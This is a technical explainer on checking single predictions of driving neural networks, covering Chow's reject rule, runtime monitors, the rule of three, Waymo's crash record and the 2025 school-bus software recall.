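# Verifying the Individual Predictions of Deep Models in Autonomous Driving and Other Safety-Critical Uses

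## What a driving model predicts and what it means to verify one prediction

A deep neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples with known answers. Self-driving cars use these networks to find the people and vehicles around them, to estimate where those will go next, and increasingly to choose the car's own path. A prediction is the network's output for one input, such as a box around a cyclist, the label "red" for a traffic light, or a path for the next few seconds. In testing, engineers compare predictions with the ground truth, the correct answers that people have recorded for a test set. On the road, the ground truth isn't available when the car needs it, so verifying a prediction means deciding without it whether the car may act on that prediction.

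### From a camera frame to a planned path

The classical design is a modular pipeline, a chain of separate components, usually in the order that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes. A perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities. A second module forecasts their paths over several seconds. A planner then produces a path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers usually call the second module "prediction", but "forecasting" is less confusing because every stage outputs predictions in the wider sense.

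Autoware, an open-source driving system, has detailed documentation of what each stage passes to the next. In its camera-only mode, a detector named BEVDet combines images from six cameras and outputs a position, orientation, shape, class and score for each object. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which covers version 2.0.0, BEVDet keeps only objects with a score of at least 0.2. (The standard detector for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, has a cut-off of 0.35.) This cut-off is a crude check on single predictions that can remove a doubtful pedestrian but cannot restore one the detector never proposed.

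The tracker then matches new detections to the objects it is already following, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. It publishes its list of objects ten times a second. If a detector's result is missing, the tracker still publishes on time, using positions calculated forward from earlier ones. This keeps the car from losing track of a cyclist for a tenth of a second, but the list can then contain positions that no sensor has just measured. The forecasting module then predicts likely paths for each object, by default using the lanes of a stored map.

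The planner receives a record for each object. Autoware's *Perception* lists the fields: a probability that the object exists, a class label with its own probability, the position, velocity and acceleration with stated uncertainties, the shape, and a set of forecast paths, each with a confidence value. The planner uses these records and the map to make a trajectory, which Autoware's *Planning component design* defines as a path and a speed profile.

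The pipeline has now reduced an image with millions of pixels to a list of objects, and an early mistake carries over into that list. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, notes that existing modular pipelines have no practical way to counteract errors that accumulate across stages while still running in real time. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a "hazard", Autoware's tracker would treat the person as stationary, because it has a static type for that class, and the forecast would start from that assumption. Anyone who looks at the records can still see the wrong label.

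An end-to-end model gives a verifier fewer intermediate outputs to check. In the strict form, one network turns sensor data into steering commands or a trajectory, with nothing readable in between. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that this makes it difficult to find where an error began. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many systems labeled end-to-end retain structured intermediate representations. UniAD, one of its examples, includes detection, tracking, mapping and forecasting but organizes all of them around the final plan. A verifier therefore needs to know which intermediate outputs a given system still exposes.

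*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a model that combines end-to-end training with explicit outputs for objects and road elements, partly so that the car can validate the model's outputs while driving. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. Both are Waymo's own accounts, and neither reports how often the layer rejects a trajectory or how often those rejections are correct.

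### Acting on an output without the answer

Write x for the input, f(x) for the model's output and f*(x) for the correct answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer, treat the whole system as a predictor joined to a rejector:

m(x) = f(x) if the rejector accepts the prediction, and m(x) = ∅ if it does not.

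The symbol ∅ stands for "no answer". An ideal rejector would measure the distance between f(x) and f*(x) and return ∅ whenever that distance exceeded some tolerance. For a class label, the tolerance is normally zero. For a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, it can be larger, since an error of ten centimetres at forty metres hardly matters. Nobody can build this rejector because f* is unknown, so every real check uses something observable in place of f*.

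A monitor on a boiler can read the pressure and compare it with the limit. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a monitor on a perception network can detect errors only indirectly, because the state of the world is itself unknown. It can compare the network's output with another sensor, the laws of motion or earlier frames, or it can examine the network's internal workings. They also stress the delay between an error and its detection. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 metres per frame, so it travels about seven metres before a check that needs five frames detects a pedestrian the network has missed.

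A pedestrian detector might receive a dim camera image at dusk and output "no pedestrian" for the lane ahead. That prediction is either true or false, and a verification check either accepts or rejects it.

| | The check accepts | The check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there (correct prediction) | The car drives on, rightly | False alarm: the car slows for an empty road |
| Someone is crossing (wrong prediction) | Missed error: the car keeps its speed towards a person | Caught error: the car slows, in time if the check was quick |

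A missed error is a wrong prediction that the check accepts, so it can involve a false detection as well as a missed pedestrian. If the detector reports a person where there is only a shadow and the check accepts that report, the car brakes for nothing.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example of the tradeoff between catching errors and raising false alarms, that the detector processes 1,000 dusk frames and gets 20 wrong. A check rejects 15 of the 20 wrong predictions and 60 of the 980 correct ones. The car now acts on 925 predictions, an acceptance rate of 92.5 percent, and 5 of those are wrong, so the error rate among accepted predictions falls from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. But four out of five rejections are false alarms. A check that rejected everything would catch every error, so the number of errors caught means little without the number of false alarms.

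### Chow's reject option

Deciding when to accept a prediction and when to reject it is an old problem. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters and assigned a loss to each possible result, whether an error, a rejection or a correct reading. The best machine is the one with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of such a machine.

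With two classes the rule takes three lines. Let p be the probability that the input belongs to the positive class, and let c be the cost of a rejection on a scale where an error costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing. In the form given by *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule is:

- answer "positive" if p > 1 − c;
- answer "negative" if p < c;
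- reject if p lies between c and 1 − c.

The answer "positive" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 1 − p, and answering is better than rejecting only if 1 − p is less than c. With c = 0.2, the machine answers only when one class has a probability above 80 percent.

Some driving errors are worse than others. Suppose that overlooking a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily. Then the car may act on "no pedestrian" only if the probability of a pedestrian is below one in a thousand. This rule is easy to apply, but it is hard to get a probability that is trustworthy to the third decimal place.

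Chow's 1957 paper could treat the probabilities as known because it assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known. No such specification exists for a city street at dusk. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that these probabilities are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were significantly wrong.

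Deep networks made the question urgent again. In cars, this is partly because engineers normally establish that software is safe by showing that the code meets a written requirement. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed the methods for doing this with machine learning and held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. They concluded that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. The standard requires practices such as reviewing source code and testing it exhaustively, but a network's behaviour comes from training data and may be encoded in hundreds of millions of learned weights.

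The component also lacks a complete specification to test against. People understand "Detect every pedestrian", but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues admit that even the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is supposed to work, is often defined only implicitly by the data the developers collected. Without a complete specification, developers can't prove beforehand that the component meets it, so part of the verification has to be done on individual outputs.

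### Three meanings of "verify"

Researchers use "verify", and near-synonyms such as "certify" and "assure", for three different achievements. Each supports a different claim.

A **runtime check** examines an output while the car is driving and flags it if something looks wrong. Using the invented numbers above, an engineer could say, "In our dusk tests this monitor flagged 75 percent of the wrong predictions and 6 percent of the correct ones, and it did not flag this one." The lack of a flag is evidence that the output is correct, but it falls well short of proof, and the percentages apply only to conditions like those in the test.

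A **statistical guarantee** limits how often outputs are wrong over many inputs. For example, at most 1 percent of predictions will be wrong, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the data used to set the limit. This rate can go into a safety argument, but the guarantee does not identify the bad frames or ensure that they are spread out. One percent of an hour's driving is 36 seconds, and a detector's errors for that hour could all occur in one dark underpass.

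A **mathematical proof** covers one input and the inputs near it, and usually establishes local robustness. *When to Trust AI*, a 2023 overview of certification methods by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, defines a network as locally robust at an input x with correct label y if it ranks y highest for every input x′ within a distance ε of x. The paper illustrates the need for this property with a dashboard image in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from red traffic light to green.

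Their definition uses the correct label y, which a moving car does not have. For a live frame, the car could instead establish the weaker property that the network's answer, right or wrong, stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. They define the "maximal safe radius" in this way, as the largest distance within which the decision does not change. The engineer can then guarantee that no alteration of the image up to a stated size would change this output. But a network that overlooks a pedestrian at dusk may also overlook her in every slightly altered version of the image.

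### Where a monitor sits

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) splits the monitored network into two steps. The first turns the input x into internal values z, and the second turns z into the output y. A runtime monitor can read x, z or y.

A monitor can check whether the input image resembles the training images, for instance by reconstructing it with a second network and measuring the error. Inside the network, it can record the range of values that each neuron took during training and raise an alert when a new frame produces a value outside that range. At the output, it can measure how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the possible classes.

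Schotschneider and colleagues find no single monitor that deals with every risk, and they recommend combining monitors. In their assessment, input monitors detect obvious anomalies well but are worse at detecting subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Internal monitors reveal more about the cause of an error but often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are the simplest, but they are less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where networks tend to be confidently wrong. The evidence for this assessment is limited for driving, because the test data for six of the sixteen methods in their overview included MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

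A monitor's position also determines which errors it can catch. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a separated rejector, which filters inputs without using any information from the model, can detect a frame that is unlike the training data but not an ordinary frame on which the model is uncertain. Detecting the latter requires a rejector that also uses information from the model. A third design trains prediction and refusal together as one model. It may work better because each part can adjust to the other, but it is harder to build.

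The 2025 survey excludes that joint design and covers only monitors that run beside a finished network without changing it, because a manufacturer can add such a monitor without retraining the network or affecting any certification the network already has.

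## Why a good average does not vouch for a single prediction

Manufacturers and regulators mostly judge driving systems by averages, such as the share of test images a model gets right or the number of crashes per million miles. For at least one driverless fleet these averages are now very good. But the safety of acting on a single prediction depends on how often the model is wrong in circumstances like those the car is in, and two models with similar averages can differ in that error rate by a factor of hundreds.

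### Average error and error in one situation

Let D be the distribution of inputs that a car meets, meaning how often each kind of scene turns up. The expected error R is the probability that the prediction is wrong for an input drawn at random from D:

R = P( f(x) ≠ f*(x) ), with x drawn from D.

A test set gives an estimate of R, provided that scenes appear in it about as often as they do on the road. Now divide the inputs into situations, such as "dry road in daylight" or "stopped school bus ahead". Write w(s) for the share of inputs that belong to situation s, and e(s) for the error rate within that situation, which is the conditional error. Then

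R = w(1)·e(1) + w(2)·e(2) + … + w(k)·e(k).

R gives the sum of the terms but not their separate values. No term can be larger than the sum, so e(s) is at most R / w(s). If R is 0.1 percent and a situation makes up half of all driving, the model can be wrong there at most 0.2 percent of the time. If the situation makes up 0.1 percent of driving or less, the limit is 100 percent or higher, so a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time overall could be wrong every time in that situation.

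If a situation accounts for 0.01 percent of cases and the model gets half of them wrong, those errors add 0.005 percentage points to the average error rate (0.0001 × 0.5). Fixing the fault completely would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 99.900 percent of the time to 99.905 percent. Engineers would have trouble detecting this change with a test set of 10,000 images, because the set would contain about one example of the situation and chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.03 points. Estimating the model's error rate in that situation to within ten points takes about a hundred examples, and engineers would need about a million randomly sampled images to get them. They can deliberately collect rare scenes instead, but only the kinds they have thought of.

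Average accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose detector A is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs in every situation, while detector B is wrong on 0.05 percent of inputs overall but on half of the inputs in a rare situation. B's average error rate is half of A's, but its error rate in the rare situation is 500 times as high.

It is tempting to go on narrowing the situation until it contains only the present frame. The conditional error is then either 0 or 1, because the prediction is either right or wrong, and nobody in the car knows which. Any usable figure has to come from a group of similar cases, and somebody has to choose the group. "Pedestrians at dusk" and "pedestrians in dark coats at dusk on wet asphalt" can give very different error rates for the same frame, and the second group, which is more relevant, has fewer examples to measure. (There is even a theorem that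 no method can guarantee a chosen error rate at every individual input from data alone, unless its answers are too vague to use.)

### Thirty-six wrong frames

A detector that processes ten frames a second and is right on 99.9 percent of them gets 36 of 36,000 frames wrong every hour. These errors may be brief and scattered, about one every 100 seconds, in which case a tracker like Autoware's smooths over most of them and the passengers notice nothing.

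The hour would have the same 99.9 percent accuracy if the 36 errors were consecutive frames in which the detector missed one pedestrian. At 50 km/h, the car would cover 50 metres during those 3.6 seconds. Hard braking from that speed on a dry road takes only about 14 metres, so by the time the detector finds her, the car may be well past the point where it could still have stopped. The tracker can carry forward only objects that were detected earlier, so it can't help if she was not.

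Errors in successive frames are not independent, because the frames are a tenth of a second apart and show almost the same scene. If a dark coat or a low sun hides the pedestrian in one frame, it usually hides her in the next. If the errors were independent, the second case would almost never happen. The chance that three given frames in a row are wrong would be one in a billion, and a car would meet such a run about once in 28,000 hours.

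The same average error rate can come from isolated wrong frames or from long runs of them. Let q be the probability that the frame after a wrong one is also wrong. The average run of errors then lasts 1/(1 − q) frames. If errors are independent, q is 0.001 and nearly every run is a single frame. If q is 35/36, or about 97 percent, the average run is 36 frames long. The overall error rate can still be 0.1 percent in both cases, because the long runs start about once an hour and the short ones 36 times an hour. Measuring q requires scoring whole video sequences and recording how long each run of errors lasts.

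Clustering also reduces how much a test can prove. If the car passed twelve pedestrians during that hour, the 36,000 frames provide closer to twelve independent trials of pedestrian detection than to 36,000. This affects any calculation of confidence based on the number of trials.

### How much a clean record rules out

The simplest such calculation is the rule of three. Suppose that n trials have passed without an event, and that the event has probability p in each trial. The chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

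n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event with a probability above 95 percent, so statisticians take 3/n as the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. After 300 encounters with stopped school buses and no violation, the bound on the violation rate is still 1 percent. It takes 3,000 clean encounters to bring it down to 0.1 percent. The bound loosens quickly once events occur, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

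The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they all share one rate, and that future trials will resemble past ones. Each assumption is questionable in driving, but the numbers are discouraging even if all three hold.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are 20 percent better than people would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, because it requires distinguishing two similar death rates.

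Engineers of flight software ran into this obstacle earlier, because aviation requires much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993) pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that confirming a rate of one failure in 10⁸ hours takes more than 10⁸ hours of testing, which is over 11,000 years for a single unit. They also examined models that extrapolate from how quickly testers find and remove bugs, and concluded that these models still require too much testing.

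Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system's reliability and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it roughly an even chance of running for another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the system will run for a million. An engineer with good prior grounds for confidence, such as a very simple design, can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those grounds, and someone has to defend them.

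A software update weakens this evidence further, because all of these calculations depend on the failure rate staying constant while the hours or miles accumulate. The strictest approach restarts the count at zero with every release, while the most generous counts all the earlier miles in full. The right answer lies in between and depends on how much of the old behaviour has survived. That is hard to establish for a neural network, because retraining can change its output on inputs that nobody meant to affect.

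### The record of the Waymo fleet

Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its comparison with human drivers over the same distance is the strongest evidence from averages so far for any driverless fleet.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
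|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

The cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020. The cars also had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

The counts come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. They include every crash in which the Waymo car hit something or was hit in traffic, regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for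 injury crashes to account for the 32 percent that, by a federal estimate, people do not report to the police. The method has passed peer review, though Waymo's own researchers wrote the papers. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day, that its cities get little or no snow, and that the data combine many software releases.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, released an outside check as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The preprint accounts for a difference in reporting. For years companies had to report every scrape, including a car touching its underside on a ramp, while people leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers identified 977 separate incidents in 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed those that happened on private property,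 under manual control or without a real crash, then read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That rate is 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, a reduction very close to Waymo's own figure. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use crash reports and mileage supplied by Waymo.

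Teoh and colleagues admit that their reading of the accounts was subjective, and they tried to err against Waymo by counting every "maybe". Another bias favours Waymo, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody in them to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. That seems a good reply, at least for the broad conclusion.

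A city that wants to know whether Waymo's driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than its current drivers do has a solid answer. An average suits this question because the city cares about total harm. Crash rates also have an advantage over tests of the model alone because they measure the whole car, including its tracker, other sensors and any checks. They rightly leave out wrong predictions that the system corrects before they do any harm. However, IIHS's president, David Harkey, confined the finding to "a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), and the study itself warns against extending it to other companies or new locations.

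An overall crash rate hides differences between types of crash, and the rate for a single type or city can be based on very few crashes. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer where one vehicle runs into the back of another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent above that of human drivers, based on two crashes. For collisions with cyclists, the study found three crashes and a rate 1.19 times the human one, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. That interval is compatible with Waymo being much safer around cyclists than people are, or much more dangerous. More miles have since made the comparison clearer. By June 2026, Waymo had counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark. But cyclists are common in cities, and most situations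 in which a model might fail are far rarer.

Crash rates are also an imprecise measure of how often the model itself is wrong. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main or possibly the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, reviewed 45 of the fleet's most serious crashes in data up to mid-2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. These findings reflect well on the cars, but they also mean that the crash rate largely depends on what other drivers do.

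Waymo also argues that at millions of miles a week, its vehicles regularly meet challenging situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that a system unable to handle many of them would not have such a low crash rate. This is sound for situations that are both frequent and dangerous, and it restates the ceiling R / w(s). For rare situations the ceiling is too high to help, and it does not apply to errors that seldom end in a collision.

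### Deaths, and the life of one software release

Even 271.3 million miles is a small sample for judging how often fatal crashes occur. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it groups with serious injuries without giving a separate count. If there had been no fatal crashes, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on their rate at 3 / 271.3 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

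The human rate to compare with a fleet's record depends on what is counted. Kalra and Paddock used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for all American roads. Against that rate, the hypothetical clean record would narrowly fail to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer match. They found that 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles outside freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A crash between two cars counts twice in this human rate, but the comparison is fair because a fleet's record also counts vehicles involved.

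At the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, about six fatal involvements would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so a record of none would be good evidence of a lower rate. With one fatal crash, the 95 percent upper bound rises to about 1.7, still below the human rate. With two, it rises to 2.3, and the data no longer show a lower rate at that confidence level. One or two crashes, possibly caused by another driver, could therefore determine whether the data support a claim of fewer deaths.

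Waymo's total rose from 96 million miles in June 2025 to about 271 million a year later. At that pace, the fleet would need about sixty more years to reach the 11 billion miles needed for a finer comparison, although it is growing and could get there much sooner.

These totals also cover many versions of the software. In late 2025 the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A release that stays on the road for seven weeks would collect 14 million miles. That is enough to detect a general decline, because the release would have about 9 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and about 53 at the human benchmark. It is too little to judge the death rate, since even with no deaths in 14 million miles the upper bound would be 21 per 100 million miles, roughly ten times the human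 rate.

Waymo therefore uses the fleet data for validation after deployment. It says it decides whether a new release is ready by testing it separately against acceptance criteria, because dividing the miles among releases would leave too little statistical power. The safety of the current version then depends largely on how well those tests cover the situations it will meet.

### The school-bus recall

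In September 2025, most of Waymo's fleet received a software release with a fault that appeared only around school buses. American law generally requires traffic to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, is out, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed, but then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

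Waymo reported the defect and its cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way. The software was on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions.

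The features for giving way to buses existed before the fault. An engineer who reviewed only those features would have had no reason to suspect them, because the change was upstream, in forecasting, and the harm appeared in the planner's decision. The features had not caused this behaviour in millions of earlier miles, but that accurate record of how they worked with the old forecasting became misleading once the forecasting changed.

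Crash statistics could not have revealed the fault either, because it caused no collisions and so added nothing to any row of Waymo's comparison. The citation rate looks harmless too. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, so 12 citations come to one per 1.5 million miles.

A parent at a bus stop would want to know how often a car that meets a stopped bus drives past it. If the fleet met 12,000 stopped buses in those weeks, 12 violations would be a rate of 0.1 percent, and if it met 120, the rate would be 10 percent. (Both bus counts are invented, and citations probably undercount violations.) NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, requests the number of times each vehicle "has encountered a stopped school bus", but neither the letter nor the recall report gives that number.

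NHTSA treated the fleet's high mileage as a reason for concern. It had opened its investigation on 17 October after a media report of one incident in Atlanta. The cars had passed 100 million miles and were adding 2 million a week, so the agency reasoned, according to NPR, that other similar incidents had very likely happened already. A situation that is very rare per mile can still occur every day in a large fleet.

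School districts had recorded more cases. Austin's counted 19 since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The recall report attributes the behaviour to the August release and dates the first known event to 22 September. If the report is right, any Atlanta case from before the summer must have had a different cause.

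Waymo did find that first event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued, through its own monitoring. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often, traced the behaviour and wrote a correction, which reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. A conditional error rate helped them catch the problem, but the process took several weeks and depended on someone having decided to keep a separate count for school buses.

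Waymo also argues in the recall report that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions were fully working while the cars passed the buses. This second layer might well have stopped a car for a child in its path. The absence of collisions fits that view but supports it only weakly. If we treat the 25 passes that the two districts documented as independent trials without a collision, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12 percent on the risk of a collision per pass.

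### The recall query of November 2026

After the correction, the car's software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers in this important area", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). His claim is about the right situation, but checking it would require the failure rate per stopped bus for both Waymo and human drivers, and his statement gives neither.

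Incidents continued after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal accident investigators at NTSB, describes one in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query's number, RQ26006, and its opening date come from *NHTSA opened a recall query* in The Machine Record, a register compiled from press reports.

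The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported that the remedy was complete. The agency wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. In the latest reports, from the second week of November 2026, the query was open and NHTSA had announced no finding.

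NHTSA's statement does not prove that the correction failed, because it relies on a count of incidents. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when the remedy was complete, whereas almost a year passed between the remedy and the query, and the fleet was driving more miles each week. The longer period could therefore have had more incidents in total but fewer for each stopped bus the vehicles encountered. The later incidents do show that the correction did not eliminate the behaviour. Either the correction was incomplete or, as the early Atlanta reports also suggest, the behaviour had more than one cause.

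Waymo's answer has the same weakness. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation is issued only if somebody records the violation and an authority acts on it. If Waymo could show that its cars had encountered 3,000 stopped school buses since the last software change and passed none illegally, the rule of three would put the violation rate below 0.1 percent. That would be good evidence, and it would require only a tiny fraction of the fleet's 271 million miles, as long as those miles included the encounters with stopped buses.

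Two recalls in 2026 involved problems similar to the one with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. A June recall (NHTSA, 2026, 26E035) concerned construction zones. In that case, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June, after it had started updating the software. Because Waymo could not yet lower the conditional error e(s) in the formula for R, it reduced w(s), the share of driving in which the error could occur.

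Such a restriction requires the operator to know which situation is dangerous, but in the school-bus fault the car already had the relevant evidence. It had stopped or begun to stop for the bus, and then a prediction about other vehicles' intentions overrode the reason for stopping. Checking that decision would have required only a rule that the car must not move while the red lights are flashing, not the fleet's error rate.

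## The failures a check has to catch

A rule about flashing red lights could have caught the school-bus fault, but a car also needs checks for failures that nobody has seen yet. The cause of a failure is rarely clear from the wrong output alone. A detector may output "no pedestrian" because low sun has blinded the camera, because the person is riding something missing from the training data, or because a computer fault has changed a number in memory. A check that catches one of these errors can miss the others, so it helps to sort failures by cause.

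### From a weakness to a hazard

The car industry's standard for such failures is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with cars in which nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Its central term, "functional insufficiency", covers both inadequate specifications and components that perform inadequately (ISO, 2022). For example, a specification might not mention flooded roads, or a detector might miss people in fog. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and the malfunctions that ISO 26262 covers.

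Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, used an earlier version of the standard to describe how a neural network comes to endanger someone. Their description starts with a "safety concern", an underlying problem such as training data with too few night scenes. This can leave the network with a functional insufficiency, which may go unnoticed until a triggering event, such as a pedestrian on an unlit road, causes a wrong output. The car may then act dangerously.

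Some wrong outputs do no harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stop sign unlike any in the training data. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

Willers and colleagues list nine safety concerns. Four can cause wrong outputs: the development data differ from the real world, the world changes after training, rare dangerous situations go untested, and small changes to an input can change the output. Two make errors harder to recognise, because nobody can fully explain how a network reaches its output, and its confidence scores are often too high. The other three make test results misleading: test data too similar to the training data, wrong labels, and metrics that ignore safety. Common metrics penalise a detector equally for missing a pedestrian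 500 metres away and one directly in front of the car. Misleading tests also weaken runtime checks, because engineers use test data to choose the thresholds at which a check rejects a prediction.

Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen. They argue that engineers need to identify what triggered a wrong output, because very different triggers can produce the same error and require different remedies.

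### Six causes of a wrong output

Networks make mistakes even on familiar inputs. Suppose a parked van half hides a pedestrian in daylight, and the training data contain thousands of similar scenes. The network may still get this scene wrong, even if it gets nearly all the others right. Schotschneider and colleagues call this a generalisation error and attribute it to causes such as overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training data. A check that looks only for unfamiliar images will accept the van scene because it resembles the training data.

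An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that the training data did not represent. Abrecht and colleagues point out that when electric scooters appeared on the streets, many datasets had no examples of them, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. That label is nearly right, but it can lead to a wrong forecast of the rider's movement. A scooter at 20 km/h travels 11 metres in two seconds, while someone walking covers about three. A forecast that uses the rider's measured speed would be more accurate than one that assumes a walking pace.

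Degraded sensing can make a detector fail even in an ordinary scene. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. In one run the car turned a corner into low sun, and glare overwhelmed the camera for about 1.5 seconds. The detector missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, although she was clearly visible before and after the turn. More training would probably help little, because an overexposed image contains little information about her. The car needs another sensor or a record of where she was before the glare.

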